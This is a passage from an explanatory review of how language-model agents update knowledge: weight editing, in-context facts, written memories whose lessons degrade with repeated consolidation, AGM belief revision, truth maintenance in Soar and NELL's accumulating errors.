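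Hase and colleagues also tested an artificial setting where the right answer can be calculated exactly, so an unclear question can't explain a failure. They generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the calculated ones.

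### Facts in context, and training on inferences

Models often handle the same facts much better when the facts are in the prompt. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 48.7% on random subjects after ROME edits. The unedited model averaged 82.5% when the prompt began with "Imagine that" and stated the new fact.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison more carefully by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as training data or in its context. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on reversed questions about the invented celebrities was near zero, while a model with the whole dataset in context got nearly all of them right. The advantage of having the material in context was smaller for nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous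 than glon".

They also disguised a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects by replacing its words with invented ones. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts in the hierarchy gave the model another way to reach the same conclusion. Putting the facts in context still worked better overall, but it hardly helped on the test most relevant here, which remained very difficult. In that test, the model learned only a category's parent and had to infer everything the category inherited.

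Facts supplied in context must also be retrieved first. Thede and colleagues stored every WikiBigEdit update outside the model and retrieved the two most similar entries for each question. This beat all the weight-editing methods on direct questions but barely improved two-step answers. The search found both necessary facts in only 10% of cases, because a two-step question does not name the entity that links them. Even with both facts, the models struggled to combine them. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, splits the question into steps and checks each provisional answer against the stored edits. With GPT-3.5, it answered 85.5% of the multi-step questions about real changes when the edits for all 1,868 questions were stored, but only 30.9% of the questions about invented changes when the edits for 3,000 questions were stored.

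Context also has a fixed size. In the theoretical analysis of *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), learning in context stops improving once there are more examples than the window can hold. Facts in a prompt are also easier to dislodge than facts in a model's weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts stated in the prompt, but a user's objections still swayed these models more easily than they swayed models trained on documents about each fact.

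Lampinen and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence, then gave it the whole dataset in context and asked for inferences that linked each document to the rest. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences greatly improved performance on reversals and syllogisms, and in many cases worked better than putting the data in context. For Elena, the model would write that she lives in Italy and that the quartet's cellist lives in Rome, then train on those sentences too.

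This widens a partial update, but only as far as the model's inferences go. The model could write that Elena lives by the Tiber only if its weights or its context already contained the fact that the Tiber runs through Rome. It would also train on its mistakes, so if it wrongly inferred that Elena had left the quartet, it would learn that error as firmly as the fact that she had moved.

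## Written memories whose general lessons drift from the evidence

An agent built on a language model can learn without training by writing down lessons and reading them before later tasks. Its weights stay fixed, so it cannot forget the way a retrained network does. However, two studies from 2026 found that such lessons often get worse as the agent gains experience.

### How consolidation loses information

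The agent attempts a task and saves the episode. A language model, often the same one, then reads the episode together with the lessons already in memory and writes a new version of the memory, which the agent loads for its next task. Researchers use the term consolidation for this rewriting of many episodes into fewer, more general lessons. If the system then discards the episodes, any detail that a rewrite omits is lost unless a later episode shows it again.

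Lessons are shorter than the episodes behind them, so the model has to leave out details and predict which ones future tasks will need. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survives 400 rewrites is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. An agent that saved its episodes and consolidated them all at once would put each detail through only one rewrite. This calculation ignores that real rewrites lose some details faster than others and can also add false claims.

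Discarding episodes can also hide a conflict without resolving it. If the shop agent deletes its record of the novel but keeps its rule about cents, its notes become consistent even though the rule is still wrong.

### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Dylan Zhang and colleagues tested consolidation on puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives example pairs of input and output grids, and the model writes a Python function that turns each input into its output. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for selecting objects, such as choosing the largest one or those inside a frame. The change made to the selected objects, such as recolouring or mirroring, varied separately from the family. The researchers therefore knew which puzzles each lesson should apply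 to.

They took 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to consolidate, so it had no wrong answers to learn from. In one version it consolidated all 19 solutions in a single update. With that memory it still solved all 19 puzzles, or 18 according to the appendix, and repeating the process for 50 rounds did no harm. In the other version, called streaming, it updated its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. (The abstract says that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but the results show that this is roughly its success rate.)

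The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and a language model may not solve the same puzzle every time. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with a single update and 55.8% with streaming. Streaming was still worse, but by 14 points instead of 47, and the single update no longer looked harmless either.

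They also ran a larger test, again ten times, on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of its attempts without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 round of streaming | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average had hardly changed, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles. Bad luck can't explain this, because a puzzle that a model solves half the time has only about one chance in a thousand of going unsolved in ten attempts. Accuracy on the other 22 puzzles works out to about 83%. The lessons seem to have helped with the puzzles they fitted and misled the model on the rest.

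For example, after ten rounds on the 19 puzzles, one stored memory contained only a single recipe: treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the recipe in its context, it looked for objects inside a frame, found none, returned an empty grid and failed all ten.

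### Stronger models and other memory systems

GPT-5.4 had to follow a fixed procedure, and an agent might do better if it managed its own memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore let four newer models freely inspect, revise and delete their notes through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The scores are for 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
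| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first, peaked after 32 to 128 updates and then declined. Part of this decline comes from comparing the last score with the peak, because the highest of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one. Comparing the last column with the first is safer. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points below their scores without memory, GLM 5.2 finished level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead. One puzzle is worth two points, so small differences mean little.

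Zhang and colleagues also tested seven published memory systems, and each one's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting. On WebShop, where an agent buys products from a simulated online store, all seven declined less with Claude Sonnet 5 than with the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, so better models may lose less.

A long memory could also distract a model even if every lesson in it were sound. To test this, Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with other puzzles until it reached about 790,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by less than four points. An automatic prompt optimiser recovered part of the accuracy lost with a badly degraded memory, raising it from 47.9% to 66.3%. But the prompt it chose instructed the model to treat stored lessons as tentative hints and to ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

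### Which part of the update does the damage

An update can do harm when the model first summarises an episode, when old lessons influence how it writes new ones, or when it edits the old lessons. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do as it updated its memory. It made 400 updates, each using one episode. Without memory, it scored 38.6%.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
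|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper identifies rewriting as the most damaging step. Removing the ability to rewrite, while still allowing deletion, raised accuracy from 43.2% to 64.0%. But hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised accuracy nearly as much, from 50.0% to 70.0%. An early mistake can therefore spread without any editing, because the model reads it while writing the next lesson. The difference between 43.2% and 50.0% could be due to chance, since scores with full rewriting varied by about that much between runs.

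Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost in the first summary. However, the raw episodes in the last row contained solutions in code. When they supplied the raw solutions in ordinary language, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with the added lessons. The gap may therefore have more to do with replacing code with prose than with generalising.

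Hiding the old lessons from the model is impractical, because it then can't tell what it has already written. When it processed eight episodes at a time, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries as a model that could see its earlier ones, and they eventually exceeded the context window. Fewer, larger updates are more promising. With 32 episodes per update and full rewriting, accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0%, compared with 43.2% for one episode per update.

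### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow experience

Zhang and colleagues then read the memories to find out what had gone wrong with the lessons, and identified three causes.

First, the model groups episodes that don't belong together. When it had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged lessons from different families. When it could keep raw puzzles for as long as it wanted, it eventually separated the families and had clean examples of all six, but this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles. In another run, the model had a lesson about frames and added a step in the procedure from the family about matching shapes and another from the family about marker colours. The result was a detailed procedure that no family in the test uses.

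Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands, a memory system called ExpeL started with the rule that, for tasks such as examining an object with a lamp, the agent should find both things and then use one on the other. After 200 updates, the rule had become "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which doesn't help an agent choose what to do. It was still the highest-rated rule in the memory, with 99 votes. ExpeL adds a vote whenever the model edits a rule and keeps the old votes when the meaning changes, so most of those votes were for earlier versions of the rule.

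In a different ALFWorld memory, an instruction to light every target with a desk lamp spread to 21 of the 38 entries, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original memory, 22 with the degraded one, and 19 with no memory. GPT-5.4 wrote the original memory and the much weaker GPT-5-nano updated it, so a stronger model might have degraded it less.

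The remaining cause is narrow experience. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the agent puzzles from one family, it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations because its lessons had become too specific. For example, an ALFWorld lesson about heating things ended with putting a mug in a cabinet, although other heating tasks require putting the object on a shelf or countertop.

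Most of these experiments used correct solutions, but an agent at work has to learn mainly from its own attempts. In one run that included failed attempts, GPT-5.4 finished with five lessons, two of which described how to shift the strokes of letter-like shapes, although no puzzle had such a rule. Zhang and colleagues traced these two lessons to a faulty line of code that recurred in the failed programs and that the model had treated as a deliberate technique.

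### How a deleted rule can return

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes one way mistakes like this can sustain themselves, which it calls error reproduction. A faulty rule in memory influences what the agent does, and the system saves a record of those actions. A model later looks for lessons in the record and infers the same rule again.

Suppose the shop agent has been dividing totals by 100 for a month when someone notices the mistake and deletes the rule. The agent's records still show dozens of orders in which it divided by 100 and nobody complained. A model that consolidated those records could easily conclude that prices are in cents. Any other rules the agent has already derived from those records would also survive the deletion.

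The probability that one consolidation brings back a harmful rule in this way is

q · α · η

where q is the chance that the model reads at least one record made with a harmful rule in the agent's context, α is the chance that it then writes a harmful rule, and η is the chance that the system stores that rule. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, for example, the probability is 18%. This doesn't establish that errors multiply, because any of the three can change over time. It does show where a system could intervene: q is zero if the system never consolidates affected records, and η is zero if it rejects every harmful rule.

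The evidence for the full loop is indirect. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as harmful if success on test tasks was at least five percentage points lower when the agent retrieved the rule than when it did not. In most of the six settings, rules derived from records that involved a flagged rule were flagged more often than rules derived from other records, by up to 55 percentage points. However, an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both those rules and the rules derived from them look harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison descriptive.

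Two controlled studies tested parts of the loop. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills, one correct and one with a wrong rule, for 30 tasks in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the wrong ones. The correct skills clearly helped, while the wrong ones led to about one more failure in 30 tasks.

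In the second study, GPT-5.5 checked each new skill before the agent stored it. This raised success on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored lessons, which suggests that such checks can help. Neither study deleted a rule and checked whether it came back, so error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has directly demonstrated it yet.

### Keeping the episodes and discarding the advice

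Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a design that stores episodes and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar episodes and either reads them directly or has a model turn them into advice. The advice can include actions to imitate, an overall strategy or warnings about past mistakes. The agent discards it after the task.

To choose between these four options, the agent consults up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option the score

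average reward + 0.5 √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of past tasks consulted and n is the number that used the option. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the agent needed an extra model call to write advice, and the average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. The second term encourages the agent to try options it has rarely used. With ten past tasks, it adds 0.54 for an option used twice and 0.38 for one used four times.

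Wang and colleagues compared this with agents that stored episodes, lessons or both, using three open models and three benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, ScienceWorld, consists of school science experiments carried out through text. The table gives success rates on separate test tasks after ten rounds of 50 training tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Benchmark | No memory | Episodes | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
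|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| | WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| | ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| | WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| | ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
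| | WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| | ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence did best on average and used slightly fewer model calls per task than the others. The most direct evidence for discarding the advice comes from a separate test in which agents wrote the same kind of advice but kept it for later tasks. Success rates fell in all four settings, from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama on ALFWorld but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen.

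The advantage over plain episodes depends partly on the settings. Wang and colleagues varied how quickly the agent discounts old outcomes when it chooses between the four options. Qwen scored 54.0% on WebShop with the default setting. With the three alternatives it scored between 44.7% and 48.7%, below the 50.7% it achieved by retrieving only episodes. Discarding advice also doesn't fully break the loop, because the agent keeps the record of actions that bad advice influenced.

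Deleting poor lessons was less effective in these tests. AutoRefine, which regularly removes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons it has used often enough to judge, did worse than ordinary stored lessons in six of the nine settings. But AutoRefine also writes and retrieves its lessons differently, so deletion may not be the reason. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, deletion helped when the model could not rewrite lessons.

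### Fast and slow memory

Both studies support keeping episodes separate from the lessons drawn from them. Zhang and colleagues base their version on complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. According to the theory, the brain has a fast system, centred on the hippocampus, that stores individual experiences, and a slow one in the neocortex that gradually learns what many experiences have in common. A single system doing both jobs would risk overwriting general knowledge with each new experience, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its ability to do sums with one when it learned sums with two. Consolidation is also selective in this account, working best when a new experience fits what the slow system has already learned.

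Zhang and colleagues gave an agent one memory store for raw puzzles and their solutions and another for lessons. At each step the agent could keep a puzzle, delete an entry or consolidate several puzzles into a lesson. It quickly filled the first store and wrote few lessons. With only the lessons, it did no better than with no memory, while the raw puzzles alone gave nearly the full benefit. An agent that could not consolidate did about as well as one that could.

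These results support the theory's account of the fast store more than its account of the slow one. Adding the lessons to the raw puzzles improved accuracy by only a few points, so the experiment gives little evidence that today's models can build a useful slow store in text. It is also unclear whether an agent should decide when to consolidate. In ten repeated runs with eight puzzles per update, accuracy after 400 steps was 47.8% when the agent had to consolidate every time and 39.8% when it could choose.

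### When stored lessons are worth keeping

Storing lessons sometimes gives the best score. In the table from Wang and colleagues, Gemma did best on ScienceWorld with both lessons and episodes. On ALFWorld it scored 98.0% with Reflexion, an older method that stores written reflections, slightly more than with Anti-Persistence. Both margins are small compared with the variation between runs. Lessons alone also beat no memory in all nine settings, so an agent that can't store its episodes may still benefit from storing lessons.

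In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, lessons beat raw episodes twice on AppWorld, both times with a system called ACE. With Qwen3.5-27B and correct solutions to learn from, ACE completed 76% of tasks, compared with 73% for the best use of raw episodes. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no correct solutions, it completed 74%, compared with 70%. These gaps are small, but the comparison favored raw episodes, because Zhang and colleagues tried six ways of using them and compared each lesson system with the best.

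*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a problem it calls context collapse. When a model has to rewrite its entire memory at every step, it tends, once the memory is large, to replace it with a much shorter and less informative summary, and performance drops sharply. A related tendency, brevity bias, leads automatic methods for improving prompts to favour short, generic instructions. To avoid context collapse, the paper's method, ACE, keeps an itemised playbook of detailed lessons, including usable code, and adds or changes individual entries.

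Zhang and colleagues recorded a collapse of this kind in one of their ALFWorld memories. In a single update, GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries totalling about 48,500 characters into one entry of 1,960. The largest of three Qwen models then completed 24 of 48 tasks, down from 37, and the smallest completed 29, down from 35, though all three still did better than without memory. An itemised playbook guards against losing everything at once, but individual entries can still become wrong. On AppWorld, ACE's score fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5.

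Storing raw episodes has its own drawback, since they accumulate without limit. A grid puzzle with its solution takes about 600 tokens in these experiments, so a million-token context window would hold about 1,600 of them. An agent that solved 100 puzzles a day would fill it in just over two weeks, and records of office or programming work are usually much longer. Retrieving only a few relevant episodes avoids this limit, but the search must find the right ones, and it usually failed to for the two-step questions that Thede and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to compress their experience.

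An agent that stores only episodes can also contradict itself between tasks, as the oblivious reasoner did. It discards its conclusions after each task, so checking its memory would not reveal the conflicting claims.

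## Finding a contradiction and deciding what to give up

A contradiction shows that at least one claim is false, but not which one. For example, these five statements about the shop database can't all be true: prices in this database are in cents, book prices are in dollars, the novel has a stored price, book prices are prices in this database, and no stored price is in both cents and dollars. Giving up any one of them would make the rest consistent. Only the rule about cents is false, so an agent that chose at random would discard a true statement four times out of five.

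### Three ways to change a set of beliefs

Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies this choice. Its standard theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM represents beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from it. No real agent works out all those consequences. On the interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, K therefore stands for what the agent is committed to believing. The theory has three operations:

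- Expansion, K + p, adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes other beliefs where necessary to keep the result consistent.

Suppose the agent believes four of the five statements and then learns the remaining one, that book prices are in dollars. Expansion would leave it with all five, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, including that the novel is free. Revision avoids this in two steps:

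K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here p is the new claim and ¬p is its denial, which follows from the four old beliefs. The agent first gives up enough of those beliefs that ¬p no longer follows, and then adds p. Under AGM, the agent treats the new claim as right, so if it had misread the novel's price, it would still have to accept the wrong price.

Contraction should also remove no more than necessary. This principle of minimal change rules out deleting all four old beliefs, but it doesn't determine which one to delete, because deleting any one is enough. The principle can also preserve too much. K contained every consequence of "all prices are in cents", including "all prices except book prices are in cents". This weaker claim is compatible with the new fact, so minimal change favours keeping it. But the agent's only evidence for it was one pair of headphones, and the claim is false in Asawa and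 colleagues' database.

### Entrenchment and the web of belief

In AGM, the agent makes the remaining choice using a ranking of its beliefs called entrenchment, giving up less entrenched beliefs to keep more entrenched ones. Logicians have proved that an agent obeys the AGM axioms exactly when its choices fit some ranking of this kind.

If p implies q, the ranking must make q at least as entrenched as p, because an agent that gives up q cannot keep p. "Electronics prices are in cents" must therefore be at least as entrenched as "all prices are in cents". This protects particular claims when a general one fails, but only those that the general claim implies. "All prices are in cents" doesn't imply "book prices are in dollars", and AGM doesn't require the agent to rank the claim about books above the general one.

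A ranking might come from Quine's web of beliefs, which has experience at its edge and logic and mathematics near its centre, where any change would disturb many other beliefs. People usually prefer to revise beliefs that little else depends on, although Quine held that any belief could be revised. In the shop, the statement that no price is in both cents and dollars is close to the centre.

However, a false rule can move towards the centre just by being used. After a month of dividing by 100, the shop agent has a strategy and dozens of saved totals that depend on the rule about cents, and perhaps one answer that depends on the fact about books. If it ranked claims only by how much depends on them, it would keep the false rule. It also needs to know what each claim itself depends on.

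### Recording the reasons

A truth maintenance system stores this information. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes programs that record a justification for each belief and use these records to find the assumptions it depends on. Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. The table applies the method to the shop agent's notes.

| | Claim | Reasons | After withdrawing 4 |
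|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headphones: stored price 1999 | Observed | Stays |
| 2 | The headphones do not cost $1,999 | Assumed | Stays |
| 3 | Electronics prices are in cents | 1, 2 | Stays |
| 4 | All product groups use the same unit | Assumed | Withdrawn |
| 5 | All prices are in cents | 3, 4 | Loses support |
| 6 | Divide by 100 before summing | 5 | Loses support |
| 7 | Novel: stored price 24.99 | Observed | Stays |
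| 8 | Prices with a decimal point are in dollars | Assumed | Stays |
| 9 | Book prices are in dollars | 7, 8 | Stays |
| 10 | The headphones and the novel cost $20.24 | 1, 6, 7 | Loses support |

Claims 5 and 9 contradict each other. The system traces their reasons back to assumptions 2, 4 and 8, a search called dependency-directed backtracking. If the system withdraws assumption 4, the rule about cents loses its support, and then so do the strategy and the wrong total. The system would keep the fact about electronics because the reasons for it still hold. It would drop the claim that all prices except book prices are in cents, because the rule was the agent's only reason for it.

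The method narrows the choice to three assumptions but doesn't determine which one to withdraw. Withdrawing assumption 8 would also end the contradiction, but it would leave the false rule in place. The agent needs new evidence to choose. The best source is a product group it hasn't yet seen, because that would test assumption 4 directly.

Such records could also help stop deleted rules from returning. If each past order included a note that the agent had divided by 100 because of claim 6, a model looking for lessons could ignore those orders once claim 6 was deleted. But a network's weights contain no such records, and a language model's notes may leave out some of what it relied on.

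### Consistency between the levels of a task

Soar, a general design for agents whose knowledge consists of if-then rules, illustrates the overhead of keeping such records in a running system. A Soar agent divides its task into subtasks and smaller subtasks, each with its own temporary memory. Although these are levels of a task rather than of generality, the claims in a subtask still depend on claims higher up and can become outdated when those change.

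*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2011) describes a simulated fighter pilot that counts the aircraft nearby, finds more enemies than friends and chooses a defensive attack. One enemy then flees, making the numbers equal, so the pilot should switch to an offensive attack. Soar's truth maintenance automatically withdrew conclusions that followed directly from the current situation. But a running count has to persist from one step to the next, so the agent stored it as an assumption, and nothing removed it when the enemy left.

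Programmers could not in practice write rules to remove every such assumption, because the full pilot program had over 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten deep, and nobody could foresee all the interactions. The Soar group therefore tried recording separate reasons for each assumption, as in the shop table. In a flight simulator this at least doubled the computing time, and the records kept growing as the agent flew, so the group abandoned the approach.

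Wray and Laird's method keeps a single list of reasons for each subtask and adds to it as the agent reasons. If anything on the list changes, Soar deletes the subtask and everything below it, and the agent restarts the subtask if it is still worth doing. This throws away some sound conclusions, but it needs much less bookkeeping. For n claims in a subtask, the worst-case work grows in proportion to n, whereas it grows with n² when each assumption has its own record.

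They compared the method with Soar's older method, which fixed the list of reasons when a subtask began. They tested both on a block-stacking task and a smaller version of the pilot program, in which a "wing" aircraft follows a "lead".

| | Rules, old method | Rules, new method | Computing time, old | Computing time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 188 | 175 | 413 ms | 392 ms |
| Lead pilot | 591 | 539 | 1,683 ms | 1,030 ms |
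| Wing pilot | 591 | 539 | 12,576 ms | 2,175 ms |

The agents needed fewer rules and less time, even though the block-stacking agent made 62% more decisions because it kept restarting subtasks. The wing pilot's large saving also came from the new method's requirement that agents store their steering commands in the top-level memory, where every subtask could see them. This stopped the wing from issuing the same command twice. Some responses became slower. The pilot took 0.95 seconds to fire a missile after an enemy came into range, up from 0.27, because changes in the situation kept interrupting the launch, but no additional enemies escaped as a result.

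Some of the original agents depended on inconsistencies. Some rules treated a conflict, such as a subtask still running after the agent had stopped proposing it, as the signal to clean up. Others relied on a procedure finishing even after the reason for starting it was gone. Wray and Laird had to rewrite these rules. Including changes made for other reasons, they deleted 111 rules, added 59 and changed 65.

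A learner that repairs a conflict may therefore lose a behaviour that happened to work. The shop agent, for example, might have learned to multiply its book totals by 100 because they looked too small. Correcting the rule about cents would then make those totals 100 times too large until the agent also stopped multiplying them.

Automatic withdrawal can also leave tasks half done. Wray and Laird mention a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove first. An agent that deletes the cooking subtask will forget the stove unless it keeps a reminder at the top level. The method guarantees consistency only between levels, so programmers still have to write rules for conflicts between assumptions within one subtask.

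### What passed NELL's filter

The beliefs that Soar deletes in this way last no longer than a subtask. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner from Carnegie Mellon University, added lasting beliefs by reading the web. It started in January 2010, ran for years and accumulated about 120 million beliefs with varying degrees of confidence.

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version of NELL with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which city is in which country. Four components proposed candidate facts, each using a different kind of evidence, such as phrases in sentences or lists on web pages. NELL promoted a candidate to a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several components proposed it. NELL then retrained the components on the new beliefs.

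Before promoting anything, NELL checked it against constraints that people had supplied. It rejected a new category for something that already belonged to an incompatible one, so it would not label a known city as an athlete. It also checked that the two things in a relation were of the right types.

After 67 days NELL had promoted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked a random sample of 100 from each third of the run.

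| Rounds of reading | Beliefs promoted | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Each estimate, based on a sample of 100 beliefs, could be off by up to about ten points, but the decline is far larger. By these estimates, NELL added about 400 false beliefs per round in the first third and about 1,500 in the last, and it kept them all because this version never demoted a belief. Part of the decline may have occurred because NELL found the easy facts first, but Carlson and colleagues warn that labelling errors can accumulate when a system trains on its own output. Their judges counted facts that had once been true as correct, so the figures leave out stale beliefs.

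One belief that passed the filter was that Dublin Airport is a city in Ireland. The constraints could have blocked this only if NELL had already placed Dublin Airport in a category incompatible with cities. The way NELL counted evidence may have contributed. For the component that read sentences, the probability of a candidate was

1 − 0.5ᶜ

where c is the number of learned phrases that pointed to it. Four phrases give 0.94, enough for promotion without support from any other component. This treats each phrase as separate evidence, but phrases such as "flew to X" and "hotels near X" fit airports and cities alike, so they could all make the same mistake.

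The filter also favoured whichever belief came first. If NELL had wrongly classed an airport as a city and the two categories were incompatible, it would have rejected the correct category from then on. In belief revision terms, every promoted belief was completely entrenched.

### How many stored lessons do harm

Sampling beliefs and asking judges whether they are true doesn't show whether they affect what a system does. Huang and Ma measured the effect directly for four memory systems: Mem0, a general-purpose memory; ACE, the itemised playbook; and Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, which turn episodes into written skills. They stopped each system partway through a series of tasks, split its memory into single claims and removed one claim at a time. For a claim a in memory A, they calculated

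Δ(a) = average over later tasks of [score with A − score with A without a].

Each comparison was repeated five times, and a claim counted as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for Δ(a) was entirely below zero. The tasks were querying a database, predicting outcomes in medical cohort studies and fixing issues in codebases. They came from three parts of CL-Bench, a benchmark for agents that learn over a sequence of tasks.

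| Harmful claims in | Mem0 | ACE | Trace2Skill | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 11.7% | 20.2% | 32.7% | 25.9% |
| Cohort studies | 13.4% | 18.9% | 28.8% | 26.1% |
| Codebases | 12.5% | 23.1% | 26.0% | 28.0% |

About 12% to 33% of the claims therefore made later results worse. Chance explains little of this, because the test should wrongly flag only about 2.5% of claims that have no effect. The test may also miss some harmful claims. If a memory contains the same bad advice twice, removing one copy changes nothing, so the test flags neither.

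A claim can be harmful without being false or contradicting anything. In individual cases, Huang and Ma found claims that relied on information the agent would not have later, claims that didn't suit the later tasks, and claims that had become outdated. A consistency check could clearly find only the outdated ones. All these measurements used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might ignore more of the bad advice.

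### Waiting for evidence before using a claim

Huang and Ma's own system, RIKA (Reliable Knowledge Acquisition), lets the agent use a claim only once there is enough evidence for it. It works in six steps:

1. After each batch of five tasks, RIKA extracts facts and procedures from the episodes. It then derives general concepts from the facts, and advice about when to use a method from the procedures. The extractors can't see the stored claims, so old lessons can't directly influence how they write new ones, as happened in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.
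2. It splits the results into claims that can stand alone, and discards any that no feedback from the environment supports.
3. It sorts the claims by how well the feedback supports them. If an observation states the whole claim, RIKA can admit it immediately. If the claim goes beyond what the agent saw, RIKA defers it.
4. A language model acting as judge compares each new claim with related stored ones and assigns one or more of six logical relations.
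5. RIKA adds the new supporting evidence for each claim to its running count and subtracts the opposing evidence. Immediate claims need a count of at least 1 and deferred claims at least 3.
6. It writes a new knowledge file containing only the claims that meet their threshold. A claim that stays below its threshold for three batches in a row is deleted from RIKA's records.

The sorting in step 3 depends on the evidence, not on the level of abstraction. "All versions of this database label finished orders 'completed'" is a factual claim, but RIKA defers it if the agent has seen only one version.

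Suppose RIKA has stored the claim "units differ between product groups". The table gives an example of each relation in step 4.

| Relation | New claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Product groups do not all use the same unit | RIKA merges the claims |
| Specialises | Electronics prices use a smaller unit than book prices | Support for the new claim also counts for the stored one |
| Generalises | This database uses more than one unit | Support for the stored claim also counts for the new one |
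| Contradicts | All prices in this database are in cents | Evidence for one claim counts against the other |
| Overlaps | Each product group has its own table | None |
| Independent | The shop closes on Sundays | None |

Evidence for a specific claim also supports the more general claim that follows from it, but the reverse isn't always true. If the agent finds that electronics prices use a smaller unit than book prices, it also knows that units differ. But it might learn that units differ by comparing electronics with musical instruments, without learning anything about books.

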